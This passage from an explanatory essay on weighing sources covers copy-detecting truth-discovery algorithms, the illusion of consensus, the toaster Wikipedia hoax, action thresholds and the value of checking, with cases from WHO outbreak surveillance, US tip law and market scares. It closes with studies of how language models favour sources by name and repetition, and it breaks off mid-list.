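| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |
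| Estimated accuracy, round 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Estimated accuracy, round 4 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Estimated accuracy, round 11 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Actual share correct | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. The algorithm starts by assuming that every source is 80% accurate, and then repeats four steps:

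1. For each pair of sources, estimate the probability that one copied from the other.
2. Give each source a vote of ln(nA / (1 − A)), where A is its estimated accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong answers. Shrink the vote if the source probably copied that answer.
3. Add up the votes for each answer and convert the totals into probabilities.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers, and return to the first step.

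Sources 3, 4 and 5 share four or five answers, so the algorithm treats them as likely copies from the start and gives their votes less weight. It also calculates a 0.87 probability of copying between Sources 1 and 2 at first, but this falls sharply once the answers they share are rated more likely to be true. Source 1 gains weight as more of its answers are accepted, and in round 4 UC Irvine overtakes BEA as Carey's employer, making all five of the algorithm's answers correct.

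Without the first step, the same loop would make things worse. Sources 3 and 4 would agree with the majority most often, so the algorithm would rate them as the most accurate and give their errors even more weight. The simulated readers who judged sources by agreement with their own beliefs made a similar mistake. Even the full method failed in simulations where independent sources were wrong nine times in ten, because those sources hardly ever agreed with one another and the method chose the copied answers instead.

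The vote formula also shows why agreement between independent sources carries so much weight. With ten possible wrong answers, a source that is right 90% of the time gets a vote of 4.5, and one that is right half the time gets 2.3. Two mediocre sources that separately name the same employer therefore slightly outweigh one good source that names another. If one of the two copied the other, the good source easily outweighs them.

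Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting gave the correct list of authors for 71% of them. Allowing for the stores' accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying to 83%, and allowing for both to 87%. A version that also treated similar author lists as partial agreement reached 89%.

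These results concern careless copying, and the method is easier to defeat on purpose. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 liars who copied everything from one another could not get any false answers accepted, but six could if they copied only half the time, which made them look independent.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google study, applied similar reasoning to a large part of the web. It started with 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. The method treated a page as trustworthy if its facts were probably correct, and a fact as probably correct if trustworthy pages stated it. The programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so the researchers had to estimate both kinds of error to avoid blaming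 a site for a program's mistake.

The researchers gave trust scores to 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They inspected 100 sites sampled from those scoring above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a page. Of the 15 gossip sites they also examined, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Popularity and accuracy were almost unrelated, which fits the evidence on retweets and rumors.

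A Hindi movie site could earn a high score by repeatedly stating that its movies were in Hindi. A more serious weakness was that the researchers had no way to detect copying among billions of pages, so they treated the sources as independent. A falsehood copied by enough sites could therefore look true and raise those sites' scores. Starting from facts in Freebase, a large public database, roughly halved the average squared error, but the researchers also used Freebase to measure the error, which may make the improvement look larger than it was.

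Knowledge-Based Trust is now mostly of historical interest. Language models do much of the combining of sources themselves when they answer from several documents, usually without explicitly estimating which sources copied from others.

### The illusion of consensus

People are not very good at this either. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. All three groups then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

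Citing four experts raised participants' agreement 15 points above the third group's rating, and citing one expert four times raised it 13 points. The participants had noticed the repetition, since they could generally pick out the experts' names afterwards. The difference between four experts and one was just as small when the articles were student essays, though the students could hardly have checked an economic forecast.

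In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that separate sources would be more believable. Yousif and colleagues report that these people also showed the illusion, but the evidence is weak. Separate experts moved them by 20 points and a repeated expert by 14, and a comparison of only about 80 people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

The illusion mostly disappeared when the claim was that someone had seen a bear at a high school: four witnesses were 19 points more convincing than one witness cited in four articles. Three more people saying they saw a bear clearly adds evidence, but it is less clear that three more economists do, since they may all be reading the same government statistics. Some of the participants' indifference to the number of economists may therefore have been reasonable. They may also have assumed that four journalists would not all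 cite a poor expert.

Later studies suggest that readers are somewhat better at telling independent sources from repeated ones. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 Americans judged 60 real claims after reading mock social media posts. According to Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, that study found a small average preference for independent sources, but only 23% of participants showed it consistently. In their own first experiment, Connor Desai and colleagues showed people up to ten posts in favor of genetically modified crops. After four posts, it made little difference whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. With seven and then ten posts, people's confidence kept growing when the experts were different but leveled off when there was only one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had much the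 same result.

Both experiments used only one topic, on which few people have firm views. The results suggest that readers eventually stop giving extra credit for repetition, but not that they take back the credit they gave the first few copies. Most news stories reach a reader three or four times rather than ten, and the illusion is strongest at three or four.

### When the press and Wikipedia cite each other

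Copying is hardest to see when it is circular. In February 2012 a university lecturer warned a class in Britain against relying on Wikipedia. BBC's *Alan MacMasters* recounts that a student called Alex responded by editing the article on toasters to say that the friend sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters, had invented the electric toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.

The Daily Mirror soon included MacMasters's toaster in a list of great British inventions. A year later, Alex wrote a Wikipedia article about MacMasters, illustrated with an edited photograph of himself. He kept adding absurd details, and when newspapers or websites repeated them, he cited those reports as evidence. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor. The Scottish government's Brand Scotland website praised the toaster, and in 2018 the Bank of England included MacMasters on a long list of candidates for the new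 £50 note.

The hoax lasted until 2022, when a 15-year-old named Adam thought the photograph looked edited and said so on Reddit. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within a day of hearing the news. Alex had meant to fool people, but the newspapers and authors who spread the story had only failed to check it.

The references made the article look well supported, but every one that mentioned MacMasters's toaster led back to Alex. A reader could have exposed the problem by searching for mentions of MacMasters from before February 2012. Books and newspapers from that period should mention someone who invented the toaster in 1893, but the search would have found nothing. The BBC's reporter instead asked museum curators and toaster collectors, who pointed to a patent that Frank Shailor submitted in 1909 for General Electric.

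### Tracing a claim to its root

A reader can trace most claims in a few minutes:

1. Write down the exact claim, including any odd detail such as a price or an unusual phrase.
2. On each page, find what supports that claim. This may be a link, a news agency's name or the words "according to".
3. Search for the odd detail and look for the earliest page that contains it.
4. Open the original document or statement, and check that it supports the claim.
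5. Group the pages by root, and count each root once.

The fourth step still matters when a page already names a respectable source. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) describes a small pilot review of 20 citations whose claims had come through an intermediary. The credited source fully supported the claim in only two cases, partly supported it in seven, and did not support it in six. The reviewer did not inspect the other five.

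*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers useful rules for the last step. Reposts, stories based on the same press release, several channels of one organization and several searches of one dataset share a root. A summary that says "multiple outlets report" has no root of its own. Two reporters who separately gather first-hand information about the same event count as two roots, and so do an original report and an analysis that adds its own verification.

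Suppose the reader finds five pages about the mayor: the first gossip site, two reposts, a summary of "multiple reports", and a page from a local radio station whose reporter spoke to a council member who had seen the resignation letter. If the gossip site has a ratio of 3 and the radio report has a ratio of 10, these two original reports have a combined ratio of 30 and raise her belief from 5% to 61%. Counting the reposts and the summary as three more gossip sites would have raised it to 98%.

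### When repetition still counts

A republished story is new evidence if the editor is less likely to republish false stories than true ones. Suppose an editor sees the gossip site's story and calls the mayor's office before deciding whether to run it. If she republishes 80% of true stories and 20% of false ones, she is four times as likely to run the story if it is true, so her decision to run it raises the reader's belief from 14% to 39%. If she republished 80% of stories whether or not they were true, her decision would add no evidence. Calling the gossip site to ask whether it stands by the story would add very little, because the answer comes from the same source as the story.

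The reader needs some sign that an outlet reposting a story has checked it, such as a quotation missing from the first report or a sentence saying whom the editor contacted. A familiar logo is weaker evidence, since even careful newspapers publish some agency copy unchanged.

Being copied a lot may also be a sign that a source is accurate, if people choose whom to copy with some care. In the bookstore data, the ten most copied stores had an average estimated accuracy of 75%, compared with about 61% among the 46 stores that the researchers could check against enough book covers. But when Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava took a simple vote among those ten stores alone, they got the right authors for only 58% of the books, compared with 71% from a vote among all the stores.

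## From belief to action: stakes, delay and the value of checking

After counting each root once, the reader has a probability but still has to decide what to do. The gossip site's report raised her belief in the mayor's resignation to 14%, which may be far too low to justify one action but more than enough to justify another.

Suppose she owns a print shop, and a resignation would bring a special election. Tonight she could buy a large stock of poster board, which she can't return. If the mayor has resigned, buying before other printers do will save $1,000. If not, the shop will lose $9,000 on board it can't use. She could also pay $100 to reserve a temporary worker for next month. The reservation would leave her $2,000 better off after the fee if there is an election, and she would lose the fee if there isn't.

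### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the gain from acting if it is true, and L the loss from acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

p > L / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. In hundreds of dollars, the poster board has B = 10 and L = 90, so its threshold is 90%. At 14%, buying it would lose about $7,640 on average. The reservation has B = 20 and L = 1, so its threshold is about 5%. At 14%, making it would gain about $186 on average. The reader should reserve the worker but not buy the poster board, even though she thinks the mayor is probably still in office.

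Only the ratio of L to B matters. A reader who can't put a number on either can still estimate how many times worse acting wrongly would be than missing out. If it's nine times worse, she needs odds of 9 to 1. Since she started at 1 to 19, her evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio of at least 171 before she buys the board. The careful newspaper's report, with a ratio of 60, would not be enough by itself, but an announcement on the city's website, with a ratio of 950, would be.

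For the reservation she needs a ratio of only 0.95, so she could have paid the fee before reading any report. The gossip made her more comfortable with that decision but didn't change it.

L should include harm to other people. It should also count a loss that would close the shop as worse than its dollar amount, because the owner would have no later gains to make up for it.

### What a check is worth

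The value of checking is the expected result of deciding after the check, minus the expected result of the best decision available now. The reader then compares it with what the check costs. A perfect check would let her act only when the claim is true, so its value is

- pB if she would otherwise do nothing
- (1 − p)L if she would otherwise act

For the poster board, the value of checking is 0.136 × $1,000, or $136. For the reservation, it is $86. A ten-minute phone call to the mayor's office is probably worth making for either decision, but a $500 investigator is not worth hiring.

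A check is most valuable when belief is exactly at the threshold, where it is worth BL / (B + L), or $900 for the board. A reader who had seen only the newspaper's report would be 76% sure of the resignation, so a perfect check would be worth $760 to her. She has more reason to check than the reader at 14%, because she is more likely to end up buying.

Real checks make mistakes. If a source says yes with probability t when the claim is true and f when it is false, the value of consulting it is

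max(0, ptB − (1 − p)fL) + max(0, p(1 − t)B − (1 − p)(1 − f)L) − max(0, pB − (1 − p)L)

max(0, x) means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first term is her expected gain after a yes, the second is her expected gain after a no or silence, and the third is her expected gain without checking. The table applies the formula to the sources from earlier sections, assuming they work independently.

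| Source she could consult next | Value for the poster board | Value for the reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Another gossip site | $0 | $0 |
| Careful newspaper | $4 | $0 |
| The city's own website | $122 | $73 |
| A perfect check | $136 | $86 |

Checking another gossip site would not help her, even if it were free. If the site confirmed the story, her belief would rise to 32%, still too low to buy the board. If it didn't report the story, her belief would fall to 7%, still high enough to reserve the worker. A check can't improve a decision if every possible result leaves the belief on the same side of the threshold, so it helps to imagine the best and worst results before spending time on a check. Checking the newspaper is worth only $4 because its confirmation would raise her belief barely past 90%.

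Applying this test to each source separately can miss the value of consulting several together. If four more independent gossip sites all confirmed the story, her belief would reach 93%. Planning to consult all four is therefore worth about $5, although consulting any one alone is worth nothing. If the sites copy from one another, consulting all four is worth nothing too.

### Waiting and partial steps

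Checking takes time, and the gain from acting may shrink while the reader waits. Suppose that a perfect answer will arrive tomorrow, but by then the gain will have fallen from B to B′. If she would otherwise act now, waiting is better when

p(B − B′) < (1 − p)L

The left side is what she expects to lose by being late, and the right side is what she expects to save by not acting on a false report. For the reservation, she should wait only if the delay would reduce the $2,000 gain by less than about $630.

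Urgency is a much weaker reason to act when belief is below the threshold, though it is still a reason to check faster. If the poster board will sell out tonight, waiting costs her $136 on average, while buying now costs her $7,640.

She may also be able to take a smaller, reversible step. Suppose the supplier offers a small batch of board that would save $400 if there is an election and cost a $50 return fee if there isn't. The threshold for ordering it is 11%, so she should order it at 14%. The large order then has to beat the small one as well as doing nothing. Compared with the small order, it would gain $600 more if the story is true and lose $8,950 more if it is false, so she should now be 94% sure before placing it.

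### Outbreak rumors

The World Health Organization (WHO) makes decisions of this kind every day. A false alarm about an outbreak can disrupt trade and travel, while a missed one can let a disease spread. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes the system WHO set up in 1997 to verify outbreak reports. The team running it asked WHO's regional offices to check important reports with health authorities in the country concerned. In the meantime, the team could put a report on a weekly list emailed to about 800 subscribers, mostly health professionals. Only officially confirmed outbreaks went on the public website.

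This amounts to using a different threshold for each audience. An epidemiologist who receives an unconfirmed report can prepare quietly and lose little if it proves false, but a public announcement is harder to take back.

Between July 1997 and July 1999, the list carried 246 outbreaks. The first report came from the media or another unofficial source in 71% of cases, yet only two of the outbreaks (0.8%) could not later be substantiated. The team had first set aside most of what it received, so the 0.8% reflects its filtering more than the reliability of outbreak rumors in general. It also followed up 69 reports that it left off the list. Most of these were real but too minor or too ordinary to include, seven remained unresolved, and four could not be substantiated. Two of those four were reports of smallpox, which WHO had declared eradicated in 1980.

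Rumors were much less reliable during the bird flu outbreak of 2004. *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005) reports that WHO's Western Pacific office identified 40 rumors, of which nine (22.5%) proved true. One officer searched the media and email discussion groups, then emailed or telephoned the relevant WHO country office about every rumor. A 22.5% chance that a rumor is true is probably too low to justify closing a border to poultry, but it easily justifies sending an email to check.

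A much larger set of records gives a figure in between. WHO (2022) reports that its offices entered 7,321 events in a shared database from 2001 to 2020 and substantiated 68% of them. Another 15% were within normal limits, 7% posed no international risk, and 5% were unverifiable. These events include official notifications from governments, which are more reliable than rumors. The African office often did not enter reports that came to nothing, which helps explain why its share of substantiated events was 84%, compared with 57% in the Americas. The starting probability for an outbreak rumor therefore depends on how much filtering it has already passed through. The bird flu figure is the closest match for a raw rumor in the press, although it comes from only 40 cases of one disease.

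The filtering is now far heavier. In the week of August 17 to 23, 2026, WHO staff and software scanned about 604,000 pieces of information, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). They picked out 31 for detailed assessment, escalated 21 and verified two new events. A June issue reported 666,000 pieces scanned, 36 assessed in detail, 23 escalated and four new events verified. In both cases, fewer than one item in 18,000 received a detailed assessment. In the Americas, the *Epidemic intelligence* page of PAHO, WHO's regional office, reports 1,418 potential signals in 2024. The office recorded 150 events that year and substantiated 92.

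Hamblion, Saad and colleagues (2023), in *Global public health intelligence*, explain that when a report gets an analyst's attention, the analyst can discard it, watch it for up to a week or two, or ask for verification. Watching makes sense when the report is below the threshold for asking and more evidence is likely to arrive anyway. In their example, an analyst sees a media article about unexpected deaths from fever, vomiting and diarrhea in a province where cholera is rare. Cholera specialists agree that it deserves a query, and the country office confirms it the next day. WHO spends two or three more days assessing the risk, then informs governments, and tells the public when cases keep rising.

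A government may lose tourists and trade by confirming an outbreak, so its denial is weaker evidence than its confirmation. Suppose a ministry denies 95% of false rumors but also 30% of true ones. Its denial would lower belief in a bird flu rumor from 22.5% to 8%, which might still be high enough to justify continued monitoring. Grein and colleagues mention the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières as other organizations WHO can ask, and Hamblion and colleagues say that WHO can report on an event while a government's answer is pending.

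An agent also risks little by waiting when answers come quickly. In 2020 the office for the Americas asked governments about 42 events. It heard back within a day about 26 of them and never heard back about four.

### Anonymous tips and the police

American courts have had to decide when police can act on a report from an unknown person. Under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, an officer needs "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone briefly and the higher standard of "probable cause" to make an arrest or get a search warrant. Courts don't attach percentages to either standard, but the lower one for brief stops is consistent with the threshold formula, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken arrest.

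In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and that the husband would fly down and drive the car back. Police watched him fly to Florida and start driving north the next morning. Courts had previously treated an informant's truthfulness and basis of knowledge as separate requirements. The Supreme Court found probable cause after replacing this test with one that weighs all the circumstances together, so that strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other.

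The prediction was useful because few people would have known the couple's travel plans. By contrast, the caller in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) said only that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found him there, searched him and found a gun. The Court ruled unanimously that the tip had not justified the search, because a tip has to be "reliable in its assertion of illegality" as well as in identifying a person. Anyone passing the bus stop could have described the shirt, whether or not they knew about a gun, so the accurate description had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Finding the gun showed that the tip was true, but not that the officers had good evidence for it before the search.

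The state had argued for a lower standard whenever a tip mentioned a gun. The Court refused, partly because anyone could then have an enemy searched by making a phone call. But it left open whether a report of a bomb might justify a search without any sign that the report was reliable. The formula helps explain why a bomb might be treated differently. If preventing an explosion is worth 1,000 times the harm of a mistaken search, the threshold is only 0.1%. But the formula doesn't account for the false reports that a low threshold will attract once people know about it, which will lower p.

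In *Navarette v. California*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) voted five to four to uphold a traffic stop based on a 911 call. The caller had reported that a silver pickup truck had run her off the road. An officer found the truck about 18 minutes after the call, followed it for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and stopped it on suspicion that the driver was drunk. The officers smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds of it. The majority reasoned that the caller had claimed to be an eyewitness, that she had called soon after the event, leaving little time to invent the story, and that people may hesitate to lie when their call can be traced.

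Scalia (2014), writing for the four dissenters in *Prado Navarette v. California*, argued that the truck's color, license plate and direction did nothing to support the accusation, because everyone who saw the truck knew them. He added that a traceable phone line deters lying only if callers know it is traceable, and that even if the accusation was true, most bad driving has nothing to do with alcohol. He guessed that drunk drivers commit 0.1% of traffic violations, and thought the Court would need a figure of at least 5% or 10% to justify suspecting drunk driving.

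The dissent seems right about the visible details, though the promptness of the call is better evidence than it allows. The disagreement about the five minutes depends on how many drunk drivers would make no visible mistake in that time, which nobody knew. Suppose the officer thought there was a 10% chance that the driver was drunk, and that 95% of sober drivers would make no visible mistake in five minutes. If 40% of drunk drivers would also make none, the clean driving should lower the estimate to about 4%. If 80% would, because the sight of a police car makes them careful, it should lower the estimate only to about 9%. The majority was in effect assuming something like 80%. But if clean driving could not have changed the decision to stop the truck, following it for five minutes had little value as a check, and a drunk driver could have hit someone in the meantime.

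### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services also handle reports from people they can't fully trust. NATO's system, which grew out of a British naval scheme, rates the source of each report with a letter and the information with a number.

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
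| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Grading the source and the information separately allows for a good source who passes on something unlikely (B5) or a poor source whose story other sources confirm (E1). F and 6 mean that the evaluator has no basis for a judgment, as with a first report from a stranger, so they are not the worst grades.

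Daniel Irwin and David Mandel criticize such systems in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019). They argue that putting subjective judgments into a standard format makes them look less subjective without improving them much. "Usually reliable" could mean 60% to one officer and 90% to another. A single letter also can't show that a source is good on troop movements but bad on politics. In practice the two grades tend to rise and fall together, so evaluators may not be judging them separately. If the grade for information depends on agreement with what analysts already believe, information that is true but surprising will get a lower grade.

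Irwin and Mandel recommend that evaluators estimate the probability that the information is accurate, revise the estimate as new information arrives, and work more closely with the analysts who use it. A probability can be as wrong as a letter rating, but an agency can compare it with what happened and learn from the difference. A commander can also compare it with a threshold for acting, whereas someone would have to decide what a rating such as B3 means before using it that way.

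### Two market scares

The false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy shows what can happen when people act before making an easy check. On September 8, 2008, shares in UAL, the airline's parent company, fell from about $12 to about $3 within minutes, and Nasdaq halted trading. The cause was a Chicago Tribune article from December 2002 about UAL's real bankruptcy, which had ended in 2006. A link to the article had appeared among the most viewed stories on the website of a sister newspaper, the South Florida Sun-Sentinel, where Google's news software found it. The page did not show the original date, and the software treated the story as new. An investment research firm then found it in a search and sent a summary to users of Bloomberg's financial terminals.

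The shares partly recovered once UAL denied the story, but still closed about 11% down. In *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011) compared the share price with the price expected from wider market movements, and found that the shares took about a week to recover fully.

Selling at once was sometimes reasonable. Suppose the shares were worth $12 if the story was false and $1 if it was true. Someone who sold at $11 would save $10 if it was true and lose $1 if it was false, so selling made sense if the story was more than 9% likely to be true. Someone who sold at $3 would save $2 or lose $9, so the story had to be more than 82% likely. The case for selling became weaker as the price fell, unless the seller had new evidence. Some sellers may have taken the fall as evidence that others knew something, but the others had read the same story.

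Several checks would have caught the mistake in minutes:

- Searching for a distinctive sentence from the article would probably have turned up the 2002 original.
- The records of the bankruptcy court would have shown no new case.
- UAL's press office could have answered a call.
- The large news agencies, which would have reported a new bankruptcy almost immediately, had nothing.

Reading the article carefully might have been enough, since it described the company as it had been six years earlier.

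Something similar happened to the whole American stock market on April 7, 2025, while investors were worried about President Trump's new tariffs. That morning a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what he was going to decide. Posts on X then claimed Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on air, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, went from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3%. The White House called the story fake news, and the gain disappeared.

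By then, several well-known names were repeating a claim that came from a single source, and anyone could have checked it by watching the interview. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on most of the tariffs, though not those on China. Investors who had bought because of the false report and held on made money, but they were lucky. As with the gun at the bus stop, the outcome did not make the report good evidence.

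### Do high stakes change what someone knows?

Philosophers disagree about whether high stakes affect only what a person should do, or also what she knows. Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) adapts an example from Keith DeRose. Hannah and her wife Sarah drive past their bank on a Friday and see long lines. Hannah remembers that it was open on a recent Saturday, so she says she knows it will be open tomorrow, and they go home. In a second version, they have a bill due and will be in serious trouble if they don't deposit their paychecks by the end of Saturday. Sarah points out that banks sometimes change their hours, and Hannah admits that she doesn't know after all. Her evidence is the same in both versions, but Stanley concludes that she knows only in the first, because knowledge depends partly on what is at stake for her.

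Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue for a similar conclusion in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002) and in a later book. They start from the idea that if you know something, you can rely on it in deciding what to do. When the stakes are high, Hannah can't rely on the bank being open, so she doesn't know that it will be open. When the stakes are low, she can rely on it, and most people would say she knows. If both judgments are right, two people with identical evidence can differ in what they know.

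Jessica Brown challenges the idea that knowledge always entitles a person to act. In her example, a surgeon has examined a patient and knows which kidney is diseased, but should still look at the chart before operating. If this natural description is right, the stakes can change what a person should do without changing what they know. DeRose instead argues that the standard for using the word "know" rises with what matters to the speaker. Brian Weatherson suggests that the stakes affect whether a person fully believes something, because full belief involves being willing to ignore the alternatives.

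Experiments have not settled the matter. Ángel Pinillos asked people how many times a student must proofread an essay before he knows it has no typos. The typical answer was two when little depended on it and five when a lot did. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer replied that a similar gap appears when the question asks about belief instead of knowledge, so it may reflect how often people think he should check. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose and colleagues gave people in many countries versions of the bank story and found that the stakes made little difference to whether people said the character knew. This weakens the argument from ordinary speech, though Fantl and McGrath's argument rests more on the link between knowledge and action.

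The action threshold applies on any of these views because it depends on a probability, not on whether the reader knows. If Fantl and McGrath are right, she has to work out what she can rely on before she can tell whether she knows, so asking "do I know this?" doesn't save her that step.

The dispute does point to a mistake she could easily make, which is to lower p because the stakes are high. The threshold already accounts for L. High stakes are a reason to look for more evidence, but only the evidence should change her estimate. Suppose she is 92% sure of the mayor's resignation and is considering the large order of poster board, with no smaller batch on offer. Buying would gain her $200 on average. If she cut her estimate to 85% because $9,000 was at risk, she would count the same risk twice and turn down a good purchase.

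She should be just as careful when passing the story on. If she tells a friend that the mayor is "known" to have resigned, she may mean only that she was sure enough to reserve a worker for $100, but a friend who is about to spend $9,000 needs to know how probable the story is and where it came from.

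## How language models respond to the name of a source

When two web pages disagree, a language model may have little more than their text and the names attached to them to judge them by. A model has a source preference if it tends to favor content because of the source it is attributed to. "Preference" here means a pattern in the model's answers and does not imply wishes or opinions. Three studies from 2026 measured such preferences in settings ranging from invented facts to live web searches.

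### Invented facts from invented sources

Tests with real newspapers are hard to interpret because the model's answer may reflect what it learned in training about the fact or the newspaper. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the facts and the sources. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things, and the tables in each pair differed in only one detail. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's birth date as October 15, 1986, and the other gave it as August 14, 1987. The model then had to choose between the two dates. The invented sources included government offices such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

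The researchers measured how probable each answer was, first with no source for either table and then with sources added. The difference is the source preference. Suppose a model gives the date in the first table a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when the first table comes from the civil registry and the second from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. Many models favor the table in a certain position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

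All 13 models favored a table with a source over one marked as having none. Eleven of them ranked both government offices and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. That ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the prompt. Models also favored newspapers with a large circulation and social media users with many followers. The preference for large circulation disappeared when the researchers relabeled the figure as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to large numbers. A person's gender, age or academic title made little difference.

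Ranking the registry first makes sense for a date of birth, because a registry records it and a stranger has probably only heard it. The preference for popular sources is harder to defend, because popularity was a poor guide to accuracy both for rumors on Twitter and for websites in Google's Knowledge-Based Trust study.

Without sources, the models had no reason to choose either date. In one version of the experiment, Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, but eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10% even when neither table had a source.

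### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against extra support for the social media side, which they added in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in preference | Side the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30 points | Social media |
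| One table that names two users | 6 points | Government |

A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, unlike a second user. Yet the models changed their answers a lot when they saw the copy, and very little when a single table named a second user. They were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of sources. People made a similar mistake when four articles cited the same expert on Japan's economy, although those articles were different, whereas the models saw the same text twice.

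The researchers also told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model worked better.

A search agent that collects five reposts of a gossip story could easily make this mistake. Removing the duplicates first would help, but reposts on the real web often change the wording. The experiment used open models from 2024 and 2025 and had them answer without reasoning step by step. A current model that reasons first might detect that two tables are identical.

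### The same article under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models using the names of real sources. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories, research abstracts and product descriptions that meant the same thing, attached a different source to each version, and asked the models which was better. For news, the models had to pick the story with higher journalistic standards. If a model kept choosing the same outlet when the names were swapped between versions, the outlet's name was probably the reason.

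The models' preferences depended heavily on the subject. They chose papers labeled as from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medicine, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Readers should also weigh a source's reputation by subject, much as the Yale students were willing to listen to a gossip columnist about movies. But there were odd exceptions, such as a physics and mathematics journal, *Symmetry*, ranking above a specialist workshop on machine translation for papers in computational linguistics.

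The models responded less consistently to credentials. When Khan and colleagues replaced the names with follower counts, some models favored sources with more followers and others favored sources with fewer. Models often treated a source described as "established in" a certain year differently from one described as the equivalent number of years old. They more consistently favored journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

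A familiar source could lose its advantage under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano favored Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck. A careless site could also gain an advantage if its name happens to resemble that of a respected one.

A model's answers about which sources it trusts don't reliably predict what it will do. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Mini directly, it appeared to favor sources with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between articles. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their choices in 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the choices but significantly stronger, and in 38 the two were opposite.

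In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles side by side. Most models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably toward the articles that now carried the favored names. Instructing the models not to favor any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

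Prompts worked better when they told the model what to look for. In a test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller in 48% of cases, and in 70% when told to put price first. But few of those sellers were well known, so the prompt had a weaker preference to overcome. Even so, telling a model to "check whether the article names its evidence" may be more useful than telling it to "ignore the publisher".

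### Choosing among real search results

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests to search the web for products, hotels and research papers, such as a budget-friendly hotel in Madrid. Each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. The model chose which results to show the user. It could search again but could not open any page.

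A site whose items models often select may simply have better items. The researchers controlled for this in four steps:

1. They removed the source names and had another model judge which of the user's requirements each item met.
2. They paired items from different sites in the same list of results that met exactly the same requirements.
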